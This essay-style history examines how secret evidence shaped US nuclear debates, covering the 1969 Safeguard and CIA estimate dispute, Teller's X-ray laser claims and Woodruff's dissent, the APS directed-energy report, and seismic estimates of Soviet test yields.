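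The dispute reached the CIA's director, Richard Helms, as the agencies were finishing NIE 11-8-69, that year's estimate of Soviet strategic forces. Helms deleted a draft paragraph saying that the Soviets were highly unlikely to try for a first-strike capability within the period of the estimate. Frank Church's Senate committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies in the mid-1970s, reported that he did so after an assistant to Laird told him the paragraph contradicted the Secretary's public position. The State Department's intelligence bureau then restored the judgement as a footnote.

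Smith, who was the CIA's deputy director for intelligence at the time, recalls in *Intelligence Production During The Helms Regime* (1995) that this episode made the agency's relations with the Nixon White House "extremely testy". History News Network's *The Appalling Story of the Nixon Administration's Decision to Bully the CIA* gives a harsher account. Its author, who wrote a book about Nixon's secret policymaking, says that Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted evidence that would frighten Congress into paying for Safeguard and pressed Helms until he gave way. By this account, Helms played down the change by saying that he served the President and had to comply with his wishes.

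It looks as if the policy changed the estimate, unless new evidence about Soviet aims emerged after June. The agencies had agreed on much the same judgement that month without a dissent, and the reported reason for removing the paragraph was Laird's public position. A more charitable reading is that the director cut an inference about intentions that his evidence could not support, which a director may reasonably do. An agreed estimate gives much less independent support to what a minister says if the minister's office can get disagreement removed from it.

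The later evidence mostly favours the CIA. In November 1970 Helms reminded Kissinger that the Soviets had tested the three-warhead SS-9 seventeen times by that April, usually enough to complete a Soviet development programme. He maintained that the CIA had been right about the missile's warheads. The SS-9 force levelled off at a little under 300 launchers, and the Soviets did not flight-test true MIRVs until 1973, on newer missiles. Those missiles did make Minuteman's survival a serious problem later in the decade. Laird was therefore worried about a real possibility, but he had claimed to know that the Soviets were already pursuing it.

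An outsider who always sided with the CIA against the Pentagon would sometimes have been wrong. Smith describes another dispute of the period, over how many weapons the Vietnamese communists were receiving through the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville. The CIA's figure was about half the military's. In 1970 the agency obtained warehouse records, which showed that the military's figure was about right.

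### Five per cent or twenty-five

The best-known technical argument of 1969 was about how many Minuteman missiles would survive an attack by the SS-9s. George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had been deputy director of the Pentagon's advanced research agency, told senators that about a quarter would. Albert Wohlstetter of the University of Chicago estimated that about 5 per cent would. With 1,000 silos, Rathjens's estimate meant about 250 surviving missiles and Wohlstetter's about 50.

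Both men relied on the same kind of calculation. It starts with the distance at which an explosion can wreck a silo, the lethal radius. This distance increases with the warhead's yield and decreases with the silo's hardness, meaning the blast pressure it can withstand. A common approximation is:

R = 2.6 × (Y / H)^(1/3)

Here R is the lethal radius in nautical miles, Y the yield in megatons and H the hardness in pounds per square inch (psi). Because the lethal radius grows with the cube root of the yield, an attacker needs a warhead eight times as powerful to double the radius.

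Accuracy comes in through the circular error probable, or CEP, the distance from the target within which half of all warheads land. If the misses scatter in a bell curve equally in every direction, the chance that a working warhead destroys the silo is:

P = 1 − 0.5^((R / CEP)²)

When the lethal radius equals the CEP, the chance is one half by definition. Accuracy has a large effect because the formula squares the ratio. Halving the CEP helps an attacker as much as multiplying the yield by eight.

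A one-megaton warhead has a lethal radius of 0.39 nautical miles against a silo that can withstand 300 psi. If the warhead's CEP is a quarter of a nautical mile, the lethal radius is about 1.55 times the CEP. The square of 1.55 is about 2.4, and 0.5 to the power of 2.4 is 0.19, so the chance of destroying the silo is 81 per cent. Hardening the silo to 500 psi lowers the chance to 70 per cent. Doubling the CEP to half a nautical mile, with the silo still at 300 psi, lowers it to 34 per cent.

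Some missiles will also fail. If a share r of them work, each warhead destroys its target silo with probability rP, and a silo attacked by n warheads from different missiles survives with probability (1 − rP)^n. The table below applies this to 500 missiles attacking 1,000 silos, with four in five missiles working. The inputs are illustrative and do not reconstruct either man's calculation.

| Warheads on each missile | Silo hardness | CEP (nautical miles) | Retargeting | Silos that survive |
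|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 1 megaton | 300 psi | 0.25 | none | 24% |
| 3 of 1 megaton | 500 psi | 0.25 | none | 32% |
| 3 of 1 megaton | 300 psi | 0.5 | none | 63% |
| 6 of 1 megaton | 300 psi | 0.25 | none | 4% |
| 3 of 5 megatons | 300 psi | 0.25 | none | 12% |
| 3 of 5 megatons | 300 psi | 0.5 | none | 31% |
| 3 of 5 megatons | 300 psi | 0.25 | three-quarters of failures | 5% |

In the last row, the attacker has three warheads on each of 500 missiles. That gives 1,500 warheads for 1,000 silos, enough to send two to half the silos and one to the rest. Without retargeting, every silo whose only warhead is on a failed missile survives. An attacker who notices the failures in time can aim spare missiles at those silos. Here, replacing three-quarters of the failures reduces the survivors from 12 per cent to 5.

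Rathjens said that retargeting was the major difference between his analysis and Wohlstetter's. Two of Wohlstetter's defenders, Amoretta Hoeber and David McGarvey, denied this in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972), a collection of letters about the dispute. Rathjens had assumed one-megaton warheads. Wohlstetter had used five-megaton warheads with partial retargeting, but early in the debate he had also given results for one-megaton warheads with no retargeting. For these he used the intelligence agencies' estimate of how many such warheads an SS-9 could carry, and about as many silos survived. In the table, six one-megaton warheads per missile leave only 4 per cent of the silos standing, which shows how this can happen. Hoeber and McGarvey seem right that the argument did not depend on retargeting alone.

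The Soviets' ability to retarget their missiles at all was still in question. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1969, accepted in his letter that retargeting was possible in principle. But an SS-9 might need hours of mechanical adjustment to attack a different set of silos. Even with electronic controls, a computer might have to calculate hundreds of flight paths in a few seconds. The American military had considered a similar system for Minuteman and rejected it. In the Soviets' place, Garwin would have built enough missiles to put two warheads on every silo.

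### Which numbers were secret

Anyone could learn the formula, and the number of Minuteman silos was public. Officials had also published figures for the threat, including Foster's 500 missiles. Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard had said that an SS-9 could carry three five-megaton warheads. A reader with a slide rule could show that the Pentagon's conclusion followed from these figures only with favourable assumptions about accuracy, hardness and reliability.

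The exact hardness of the silos was secret, as were the agencies' detailed estimates of the SS-9's accuracy and of how many smaller warheads it could carry. Outsiders had to infer these figures from official charts and scattered remarks, which led to further quarrels. Jerome Wiesner of MIT, who had been President Kennedy's science adviser, claimed to be using the Pentagon's official probability of destroying a silo and said that Foster was not. Hoeber and McGarvey called the claim completely unwarranted. Readers who had not seen the official number could not settle the matter.

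Access would have settled that quarrel, but much of the uncertainty was about things nobody knew. No intelligence agency could observe the Soviet force of 1975 or how either side's missiles would perform in a nuclear war. Philip Morse, who had directed the US Navy's operations research in the Second World War, wrote in his letter that designers' estimates of American weapons had usually been about three times too optimistic in battle. Soviet missiles might have done no better. If each warhead in the attack in the table's fifth row has only a third of the expected chance of destroying a silo, the share of silos that survive rises from 12 per cent to 64 per cent. Morse thought it unscientific to argue about errors of 5 or 25 per cent in the calculation before anyone had established the inputs to the same accuracy.

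His objection makes both Wohlstetter's estimate of 5 per cent and Rathjens's more reassuring estimate of a quarter unreliable as predictions. A cautious government might still plan for the worse figure, but it should then say that it is planning for a bad case.

### The Operations Research Society's inquiry

In November 1969 Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America to examine his opponents' professional conduct. The society represented people who use mathematics to analyse military and business decisions. It appointed a committee, which invited Rathjens, Wiesner and their MIT colleague Steven Weinberg to take part, but they refused. In its report, which filled the September 1971 issue of the society's journal, the committee criticised all three men and, to a lesser extent, the Stanford physicist Wolfgang Panofsky.

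Some of the committee's criticisms were easy to check. One was that a paper by the three MIT professors had charged the cost of all twelve Safeguard sites to the defence of Minuteman, although the system had other purposes. The committee also accused the opponents of ignoring a serious form of attack. The opponents had argued that the Soviets could not hit the bombers and the silos together without giving one or the other enough warning to escape. But planners had studied an attack in which missiles from submarines would keep exploding over the Minuteman fields, so that nothing could be launched before the Soviet ICBMs arrived. Garwin thought the coordination very difficult and said nobody had proposed a reasonable way to do it. Hoeber and McGarvey said their own calculations showed that the attack deserved serious concern, but they did not include those calculations in their letter.

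Critics mainly replied that the committee had judged the arithmetic and avoided the question before Congress, which was whether to build Safeguard. George Kistiakowsky, Herbert Scoville and Herbert York, all former government science or intelligence officials, said this in a joint letter. They added that Wohlstetter, a party to the dispute, had suggested the issues for the committee to examine. Garwin counted 63 pages on the debate, mostly about individuals' errors, of which fewer than two dealt with the basic question of how easily the Soviets could defeat the system.

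That question had two parts. One was whether the United States needed Minuteman to survive in large numbers when it also had bombers and missile submarines. Even Leslie Edie, a vice president of the society who defended the inquiry, agreed that the aim of national defence was "certainly not the percent of Minuteman missiles surviving". The other was whether Safeguard would make much difference. Minuteman did not need it against a small attack, and a large enough attack would overwhelm it. Garwin argued that the range of attacks in between was narrow, partly because the system relied on two radars that the Soviets could attack first. He compared Safeguard to a 200-foot rope sold to a climber who had to descend 300 feet. Hoeber and McGarvey answered that the height of the cliff was not fixed and that the United States could expand the defence as the threat grew. But Congress was being asked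 to buy the system as proposed, so Garwin's question about its value was fair.

The committee also made a mistake in proposing a rule for future debates that would require supporters of missile defence to show that it was desirable in one reasonable set of future circumstances, but opponents to show that it was undesirable in all of them. Garwin pointed out that the same rule would make people buy any insurance policy that might someday pay out, whatever it cost. Stanley La Vallee, who otherwise welcomed the inquiry, also objected to the unequal burden of proof. The rule would be especially unfair when the evidence is secret, because an official can nearly always describe one alarming future that outsiders cannot rule out.

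None of this shows that the committee was wrong about the errors it found. Hugh Miser, the journal's editor, said that no critic had disproved any of its findings, and most of the critics' letters dealt with its scope and its right to judge non-members. But politicians and journalists used the report as a verdict on Safeguard. Senator Henry Jackson, Safeguard's strongest supporter in Congress, put the committee's criticisms into the *Congressional Record*, and the White House congratulated the society. The columnist Joseph Alsop praised the report and attacked the opponents' honesty, while Senator Symington, Alsop's old ally on the missile gap, put Garwin's criticism into the *Record*.

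### The critics of defence intellectuals

Several writers had already argued that experts on nuclear strategy claimed more authority than their knowledge justified. They mainly criticised appeals to technical expertise, but their argument also applies to appeals to secret evidence.

Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician who worked on game theory, argued in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) that the theory can help find the best choice in a conflict only after somebody has specified how much each side values each outcome. Mathematical skill, in his view, could not justify those values. Strategists often took them from Cold War politics, along with the assumption that the Soviets were implacably hostile, and then presented the result as rational calculation.

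Philip Green, a political scientist, argued in *Deadly Logic* (1966) that deterrence theorists used the language of science to present contestable political judgements as technical findings. This discouraged citizens from taking part in decisions they were entitled to make. Noam Chomsky, a linguist at MIT, was blunter in *The Responsibility of Intellectuals* (1967), an essay mainly about the Vietnam War. He doubted that experts on foreign affairs had any well-tested theory that a layman could not understand, and thought people should question both the quality of the experts' knowledge and the purposes it served.

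The argument over Safeguard supports these critics on several points. The number of surviving weapons needed to deter an attack depends partly on values and partly on a guess about Soviet leaders. The committee's burden of proof was public and plainly lopsided. Laird's inference from a large missile to a first-strike plan was also open to criticism, because such a missile has other possible uses. A citizen who accepted every secret number in the debate could still have rejected Safeguard by arguing that the submarines would survive.

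The critique is much weaker when the dispute depends on a count. Corona's photographs disproved the missile gap, which no amount of philosophical sophistication could have done. Officials with access to classified intelligence know more about such facts than outsiders, who in 1969 could not work out from public sources how many SS-9s the Soviets had or where their test warheads had landed.

Soviet intentions fall between these cases. Intelligence can provide evidence of them, such as an intercepted order or the pace of construction, but that evidence is seldom conclusive. An outsider therefore had good reason to trust Laird's count of existing SS-9s much more than his claim about their purpose.

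### Who had the clearances

Chomsky and Green criticised the system from outside. York, who had directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, noticed that critics like them had been missing from an earlier debate inside it. In 1949 President Truman's advisers argued in secret about whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. Many scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb, including Oppenheimer, opposed it. In his book *The Advisors*, which Hugh Miall quotes in a 1987 chapter also called *Secrecy*, York describes the argument as one between moderates and hawks, or perhaps hawks and "superhawks", with no committed doves because "none of them had the necessary clearances".

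Miall concludes that rules meant to protect nuclear secrets had also restricted the decision to people who were prepared to accept nuclear weapons. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a pacifist is unlikely to seek work in a weapons laboratory and a security officer may hesitate to clear one who does. Agreement among insiders can therefore reflect who became an insider as well as what the evidence shows. Yet Oppenheimer's opposition shows that clearance did not make people support every weapon, and York's point is that the range of opinion was narrow.

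In the 1969 debate, Rathjens and Wiesner had held senior government posts and knew how officials produced such calculations, which is one reason the Pentagon had to answer them. But sceptics with clearances help only if officials consult them before deciding. According to Garwin's letter, Foster told a Senate committee that he had discussed Safeguard with the President's Science Advisory Committee before the decision. Garwin, who was a member of the advisory committee, said that Foster first brought Safeguard to them on 17 March, three days after Nixon had announced the decision.

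## The X-ray laser and secret test results, 1983–1988

President Nixon had wanted missile defences mainly to protect Minuteman silos. On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called for a much more ambitious defence, one that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Scientists in the resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), looked for ways to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. One candidate was the X-ray laser, a project of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. A nuclear bomb would power the laser, which would fire narrow beams of X-rays at missiles that might be thousands of kilometres away in the instant before the explosion destroyed it.

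The atmosphere absorbs X-rays, so the weapon would have to work at high altitude, either from orbit or after a rocket had carried it up. Livermore's scientists set a target for the beam's brightness, meaning how much power it concentrates in one direction. They called the original concept Excalibur. In 1984 calculations suggested a far brighter version, which they called Super-Excalibur. They needed underground nuclear tests to find out whether either idea worked, and the government kept the results secret.

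### Teller's letters

The laser's most famous advocate was Edward Teller, a founder of Livermore whom newspapers called the father of the hydrogen bomb. He described the laser's progress in classified letters to senior officials. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigated federal programmes for Congress, quoted parts of the letters in *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988).

On 22 December 1983 Teller told George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, that three quantities measured in a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the X-ray laser was ready for engineering. A year later he wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, mostly about Super-Excalibur. He told Nitze that "a single X-ray laser module the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the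 entire Soviet land-based missile force. Livermore had by then begun experiments on some components but had not carried out a nuclear test of the Super-Excalibur concept.

Teller hedged his forecast, telling McFarlane that success would take "considerable luck" and might come "in principle" within a certain time. GAO replaced the time with "within a few years" in its public version because the original wording was classified, so readers could not check exactly when the forecast was due.

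In April 1985 Teller's Livermore colleague Lowell Wood briefed William Casey, the director of the CIA. Wood showed artist's drawings of the weapon in use and listed five conditions that he said the nuclear tests had met. The Los Angeles Times article *Pssst. Want to Know a Secret?* describes its writer's chance meeting with Teller at San Jose airport the same month. By this account, Teller was eager to talk about a secret test two weeks earlier and implied that it had succeeded.

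### Woodruff's unsent corrections

Roy Woodruff, the associate director responsible for the X-ray laser programme, drafted a correction within a week of Teller's letter to Keyworth. He wanted to change "essentially quantitative agreement" to "solid qualitative agreement", and to say that the laser was not ready for engineering because critical physics experiments remained. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that he not send it, reasoning that Keyworth was a physicist, had been to briefings on the programme, and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist".

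Woodruff reached Keyworth anyway, through a memorandum in January 1984 and a short meeting in February. But the memorandum weakened part of his complaint, because it described two of Teller's three results as "in excellent quantitative agreement with predictions", which is if anything stronger than Teller's wording. GAO could find no agreed number that separated quantitative from qualitative agreement, so even someone with the data could not have settled that dispute. The claim about engineering was more definite, and Woodruff had support in disputing it from his successor, George Miller, who told GAO that the laser had not been ready in 1983 and still was not in 1988.

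Woodruff's draft letter to Nitze, dated 31 January 1985, was blunter. He wrote that at current funding, Livermore could not reach even Excalibur's brightness by the end of the century. About $150 million a year might bring it within reach, but a complete weapon would take more years and several billion dollars after that. He thought it "not impossible, but very unlikely" that anyone would ever build something like the desk-sized weapon. Batzel again preferred that he not send the letter. Batzel told GAO that he had no problem with the letter's comments on the laser but did not want Woodruff asking Nitze for money, because budget requests had to go through the Department of Energy. Woodruff could have met this reasonable objection by cutting the passages about funding.

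Instead he briefed Nitze in person for about two hours and left nothing in writing. He did not write to McFarlane, because he assumed Batzel would object again, and he could not get a meeting with Casey.

The test results existed, but qualified people with access to them disagreed about how close the results brought the laboratory to a weapon. The summary McFarlane received came from Teller, the project's leading enthusiast, and left out Woodruff's objections. Nitze heard the objections once but had only Teller's version on paper. Batzel's defence of the first letter was much weaker for the later ones, because Keyworth knew both the physics and Teller and could discount his optimism, while McFarlane was a former Marine officer.

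Woodruff asked to leave his post on 29 October 1985, arguing that by staying he would lend his technical credibility to Teller's and Wood's statements. In a grievance to the University of California, which ran Livermore, he said that Batzel had then downgraded him to an entry-level analyst. A group of scientists who mostly opposed SDI made the grievance public in October 1987. *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) quotes Woodruff's reply when the newspaper asked him which statements were wrong. He said, "You will never know", because the information was "legitimately classified".

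So the dissenter was also appealing to undisclosed evidence. Outsiders could not tell from this who was right, but they learned that a senior insider rejected the optimistic account. Energy Secretary John Herrington did not want such disagreements aired in public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*, he said that opponents of SDI were exploiting Woodruff's criticism.

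### A beam that disturbed its own measurement

While the letters and briefings were circulating, Livermore's scientists discovered a problem with the evidence itself. The laser pulse was so intense that it interacted strongly with the instrument measuring it. The scientists could still see that the device had produced a laser beam, but they could not be sure how powerful it was, and a weapon would need a beam strong enough to destroy a missile.

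In June 1985 Livermore presented its results to the office that ran SDI. GAO's earlier review, *SDI Program* (1986), reports that Livermore held another briefing in July to correct them. Wood's briefing to Casey in April had relied on the uncorrected results. Most of the Livermore scientists GAO later asked thought his claim about laser energy had been technically correct on the figures available at the time, if the energy was measured at the laser rather than at the target. Some thought his statements could mislead. On this evidence, Wood passed on a laboratory error in good faith, but an honest error can spread widely when few people are allowed to examine the measurements.

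Several people with access to the secret test results examined them. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in November 1985 that scientists at Livermore, at the rival Los Alamos laboratory and in JASON, a group that advises the government on defence science, had found serious technical problems. GAO interviewed everyone the newspaper had named as a critic or reviewer. These people had identified problems that the programme needed to address but generally supported it, and none doubted that the device had produced a laser beam.

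The newspaper had also reported a "design flaw" in the instruments. GAO agreed with the Department of Energy that there was none "as such", but said it could not explain why in an unclassified document. Readers had to take this on trust as well, although GAO was not promoting the laser.

### GAO's review of 1988

After Woodruff's grievance became public, Representative George Brown asked GAO to look into the disputed statements. GAO compared what Teller and Wood had told officials with what Livermore's managers, including Woodruff, had told them through official channels. It concluded in June 1988 that the managers had made statements similar to most of those Woodruff called "overly optimistic and technically incorrect". It also found that knowledgeable Livermore scientists did not generally agree on whether the statements were accurate.

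This finding counts only slightly against Woodruff, because GAO accepted the official statements as its standard without verifying them and did not try to determine whether either side was correct. Two accounts from the same laboratory could agree and still both be too optimistic.

The agreement is especially weak evidence on Super-Excalibur, because Livermore's managers began to mention its brightness goal to outsiders shortly after Teller's letters of December 1984 and may have been following his lead. On Excalibur, the managers' dates fitted Teller's but assumed funding that never arrived. GAO did not search the official records for anything like Teller's most striking claim, the desk-sized weapon, on the ground that it was a possible use of something still mainly theoretical. Batzel had told a House committee in February 1986 that no data supported the claim, though he later added that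 none refuted it.

Most of the scientists who gave GAO an opinion on Teller's timing for Super-Excalibur called it conceivable or not impossible. Woodruff had himself written "not impossible", but his complaint was about the odds. An official deciding how to negotiate with the Soviet Union needed to know whether the phrase meant one chance in two or one in a hundred.

The Department of Energy had already commissioned two investigations, one by George Dacey, a former president of Sandia, another weapons laboratory, and one by John Foster. Foster had once directed Livermore and had defended Safeguard in 1969 as the Pentagon's research director. Both concluded that Teller and Wood were optimistic but had spoken as individuals. Foster reported that the officials who heard Teller and Wood, including Keyworth, Nitze and McFarlane, did not feel misled. That is some evidence in Keyworth's case, but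 an official who has heard only one side may be unable to tell that it misled him. Dacey thought Batzel had acted within his authority, though he conceded that the record would have been more complete with more of Woodruff's views in writing.

Representative Pete Stark called GAO's review "inaccurate, misleading, and biased" and asked the agency to retract it. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989) reported that GAO refused and stood by its conclusions.

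### The physicists' study

In November 1983, a month before Teller's first letter, the governing council of the American Physical Society (APS) authorised its own study of directed-energy weapons, which use lasers or particle beams. The APS, the main professional body for American physicists, wanted people with access to secret information to write a report that anyone could read. Some AI companies now offer outside reviewers the same arrangement.

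Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard, who had won a Nobel prize for work with lasers, and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories, who had invented the carbon dioxide laser, led the panel. It had fifteen members, plus an executive officer and a consultant. Five members came from the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, Sandia, the military academy at West Point and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, most of the others came from universities, and none came from Livermore. A separate committee of six reviewed the panel's work. It included Michael May of Livermore and two veterans of the Safeguard dispute, Wolfgang Panofsky and Herbert York.

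Private sources funded the panel, but it needed and received the government's cooperation. Military agencies, laboratories and contractors gave it classified briefings. The panel's charter excluded any evaluation of how a nuclear explosion would power an X-ray laser, which it called "an inherently classified subject", although a sub-committee reviewed the laser's progress.

Getting the text cleared took seven months. In September 1986 the panel gave the SDI office more than 800 typed pages that it believed contained nothing secret. In December the office replied that it considered about half of the report classified. Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons* (1987) reports that panel members and officials then went through the text paragraph by paragraph, and the members rewrote the offending parts, often substituting their own calculations or references to published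 work. Several more agencies then read it. In March 1987 the SDI office returned a version with cuts, which the panel rejected because they removed material crucial to the report. After negotiations the government restored some of the material, and the society released the report on 23 April.

The office running SDI thus helped decide what the public could read about SDI's prospects. The panel's main protection was that it could refuse to sign a badly cut text. The review committee acknowledged "small but significant deletions", notably of detail about how the Soviets might defeat the weapons, and these cuts if anything weakened the sceptics' case.

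*Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons* (1987), by Bloembergen, Patel, Petras Avizonis and colleagues, found that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defence. The table gives the panel's figures, except for the improvement needed in the free-electron laser, which is calculated from the peak powers in the report.

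| Weapon | What researchers had achieved | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen or deuterium fluoride laser | over 200 kilowatts | at least 100 times |
| Excimer laser | about 10 kilojoules per pulse | at least 10,000 times |
| Atomic iodine laser | 5 kilowatts | at least 100,000 times |
| Free-electron laser | about 1 megawatt at its peak | 100,000 to 1 million times |
| X-ray laser | a working laser of undisclosed power | no figure given |

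The panel estimated that it would take at least a decade of intensive research just to learn enough for an informed decision about such weapons. It said that Livermore had demonstrated an X-ray laser, but that nobody had proven that a militarily useful one was possible. The panel had reviewed the programme's progress, and its conclusion contradicted Teller's view that only engineering remained. But this was the only verdict in the table without a number, so outsiders still had to trust the panel's judgement on the weapon they were least able to investigate themselves.

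### Arguments over the panel's numbers

SDI's supporters attacked the report within weeks. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987) collects their replies, including a statement that Wood and Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos made to a group of Republican congressmen. The two men said the report contained errors by factors of 10 to 100, all of which made missile defence look harder than it was.

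Because the panel had published its figures, readers could check some of these charges. The panel said that electrically powered weapons such as particle beams would need about a billion watts. Wood and Canavan multiplied a current of a tenth of an ampere by 100 million volts to get a beam of 10 million watts, then tripled that to get an electricity supply of 30 million watts. The panel assumed the same current at a few hundred million volts, which implies a supply of roughly 100 million watts. Wood and Canavan therefore seem to have found a real discrepancy, though closer to tenfold than the thirtyfold they claimed.

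Wood and Canavan's complaint about chemical lasers was weaker. They said that SDI had already tested a laser at more than 1,000 kilowatts, while the panel's summary mentioned only 200. But the panel had specified 200 kilowatts "with acceptable beam quality", and Wood and Canavan admitted that no single device had yet combined the necessary power, efficiency and beam quality.

They argued differently about the X-ray laser. The panel had cited a published analysis of the laser's limits. They replied that every panel member briefed on the subject knew this analysis was "ludicrously" wrong, but they did not say what the errors were. The panel may have cited it partly because the clearance process encouraged members to use open sources, in which case secrecy had weakened the public argument on both sides.

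Avizonis, a panel member from the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, also dissented in part. He told the *Albuquerque Tribune* that the ten-year estimate was a "tremendous" overgeneralisation, because some technologies were much further along than others. He thought the report showed that no law of physics ruled the weapons out, but agreed that nobody could yet know whether they would be effective.

Wood and Canavan ended by saying that the corrected report would contain no surprises, and that even its decade-long timescales were familiar to people in the field. This complaint is odd, because they also considered the report far too pessimistic. If specialists already expected to need another decade, the panel did the public a service by saying so.

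### The case for continuing the research

A person could reject Teller's forecasts and still support the X-ray laser. The Department of Energy argued that the United States could judge the potential of a Soviet X-ray laser only by doing the research itself. The APS panel gave this argument some support by warning that such a laser, if built, would be a particularly serious threat to defensive satellites, which are easier to damage than missiles. If so, the research mattered to SDI's designers even if the laser never shot down a missile.

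Woodruff wanted the work to continue. In an internal draft of February 1985, he called Super-Excalibur a very good idea that Livermore should develop as fast as possible, but wrote that it was "much too early to sell this as anything more than a concept". He disagreed with Teller about what to tell the government. A government can sensibly fund research that will probably fail, provided success would matter enough.

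As the American negotiator, Nitze needed an accurate account of the laser's prospects to decide what it was worth trading away. Supporters could argue that the Soviets might make concessions to stop a weapon they feared, whether or not it would ever work, but that would be a reason to impress Soviet negotiators rather than Nitze.

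## Alleged Soviet test-ban violations and independent seismology, 1974–1988

People outside the weapons laboratories could not tell whether a bomb under the Nevada desert had powered an X-ray laser, but with good seismometers they could tell roughly how big the explosion was, even from another continent. In July 1985 instruments in Norway clearly recorded a Soviet test of only a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away, according to *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment. People without clearances could therefore check much of the Reagan administration's charge that the Soviet Union had tested bigger weapons than a treaty allowed.

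### The limit and the charge

President Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. It forbids underground weapon tests of more than 150 kilotons, about ten times the explosive force of the Hiroshima bomb. The American arms control agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100, but Defense Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993). Both governments said they would observe the limit from 1976, although the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. They also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because designers cannot predict exactly how powerful a new weapon will be.

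In March 1983 President Reagan told a news conference that there was every reason to believe the Soviets had broken the treaty many times. His formal finding of January 1984 was much more guarded. In the fact sheet, which the Reagan Library has published, the government called the evidence "ambiguous" and said it had been "unable to reach a definitive conclusion", but still described a number of Soviet tests as "a likely violation of legal obligations".

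Later reports had public and classified versions. When Reagan sent both to Congress in December 1985, he wrote that the additional information, "especially in the detailed classified report", would significantly increase understanding of Soviet violations. A citizen who found little evidence in the public version could therefore suppose that the proof was in the classified one.

The dispute also affected whether the United States would accept further limits on testing. The New York Times reported in December 1986 that Reagan had promised to ask the Senate to approve the treaty but would not let it take effect until the Soviets agreed to new ways of checking compliance. In return, the House of Representatives dropped its attempt to ban all but the smaller tests.

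### From a tremor to a yield

An underground explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards and sends P waves through the Earth, which travel by compression, as sound does. Seismologists measure the largest swing that these waves make on a recording, divide it by the length of one cycle, take the logarithm and correct for distance. The average over many stations is the explosion's magnitude, m. They then work out the yield from a formula of this kind:

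m = a + b log10(Y)

Here Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants that seismologists fit to explosions of known size. American officials fitted theirs to tests in Nevada and a few French tests in the Sahara, and kept the values secret. But the government had published the yields of enough American tests for outsiders to fit their own. Jack Evernden of the US Geological Survey and Gerald Marsh of Argonne National Laboratory did so in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (1987). For large explosions in Nevada, Evernden and Marsh gave a formula that is equivalent to:

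m = 3.96 + 0.8 log10(Y)

With constants from Nevada, this formula overestimates the yields of Soviet tests because the rock beneath the test sites differs. Nevada lies in a geologically young region that tectonic plate movements are still deforming. The rock deep beneath its test site is unusually hot and may be partly molten, so it absorbs much of the energy of P waves passing through it. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold, solid rock that transmits the waves with little loss, so the same bomb produces a larger magnitude there.

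An American test had already shown how large this error could be. In 1965 the United States set off Longshot, an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula of the time gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

Seismologists correct for the difference by raising the constant a. Evernden and Marsh's best estimate for Semipalatinsk was an increase of 0.45, which gives:

m = 4.41 + 0.8 log10(Y)

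Suppose stations around the world measure a magnitude of 6.2, about that of the largest Soviet tests after 1976. With Nevada's constants, log10(Y) is (6.2 − 3.96) / 0.8, or 2.80, and the yield is about 630 kilotons. With the constants for Semipalatinsk, log10(Y) is (6.2 − 4.41) / 0.8, or about 2.24, and the yield is about 173 kilotons. The same magnitude therefore gives two yields that differ by a factor of nearly 3.7.

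The table shows how the result depends on the correction. The official value from 1977 was 0.2, and academic seismologists commonly estimated 0.35.

| Correction | Yield of a test of magnitude 6.2 | Magnitude of a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|
| none | 630 kilotons | 5.70 |
| 0.2 | 355 kilotons | 5.90 |
| 0.35 | 230 kilotons | 6.05 |
| 0.45 | 173 kilotons | 6.15 |

If 0.45 was the right correction, the official one would have made a Soviet test at the 150-kiloton legal limit look like one of about 310 kilotons.

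### Finding the correction from outside

The obvious way to find the right correction was to record an explosion of known yield at the Soviet site. American seismologists could not do this, but they had other methods. One used surface waves, which an explosion produces along with P waves. Surface waves travel along the top of the Earth, so they mostly avoid the hot rock deep under Nevada. Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes of Columbia University used them in *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* (1984) and confirmed that the difference between the two sites was large. When Evernden and Marsh compared the two kinds of wave for 33 Soviet tests, the Nevada formula for P waves gave yields three to four times higher than the surface waves did.

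Hot rock also slows P waves, so their travel times provide another estimate. Part of the evidence on whether the Soviets were cheating came from their own routine bulletins, which for decades had listed the times at which earthquake waves reached Soviet stations, including one at Semipalatinsk. Evernden and Marsh got their figure of 0.45 from these times, and the surface waves indicated about the same value.

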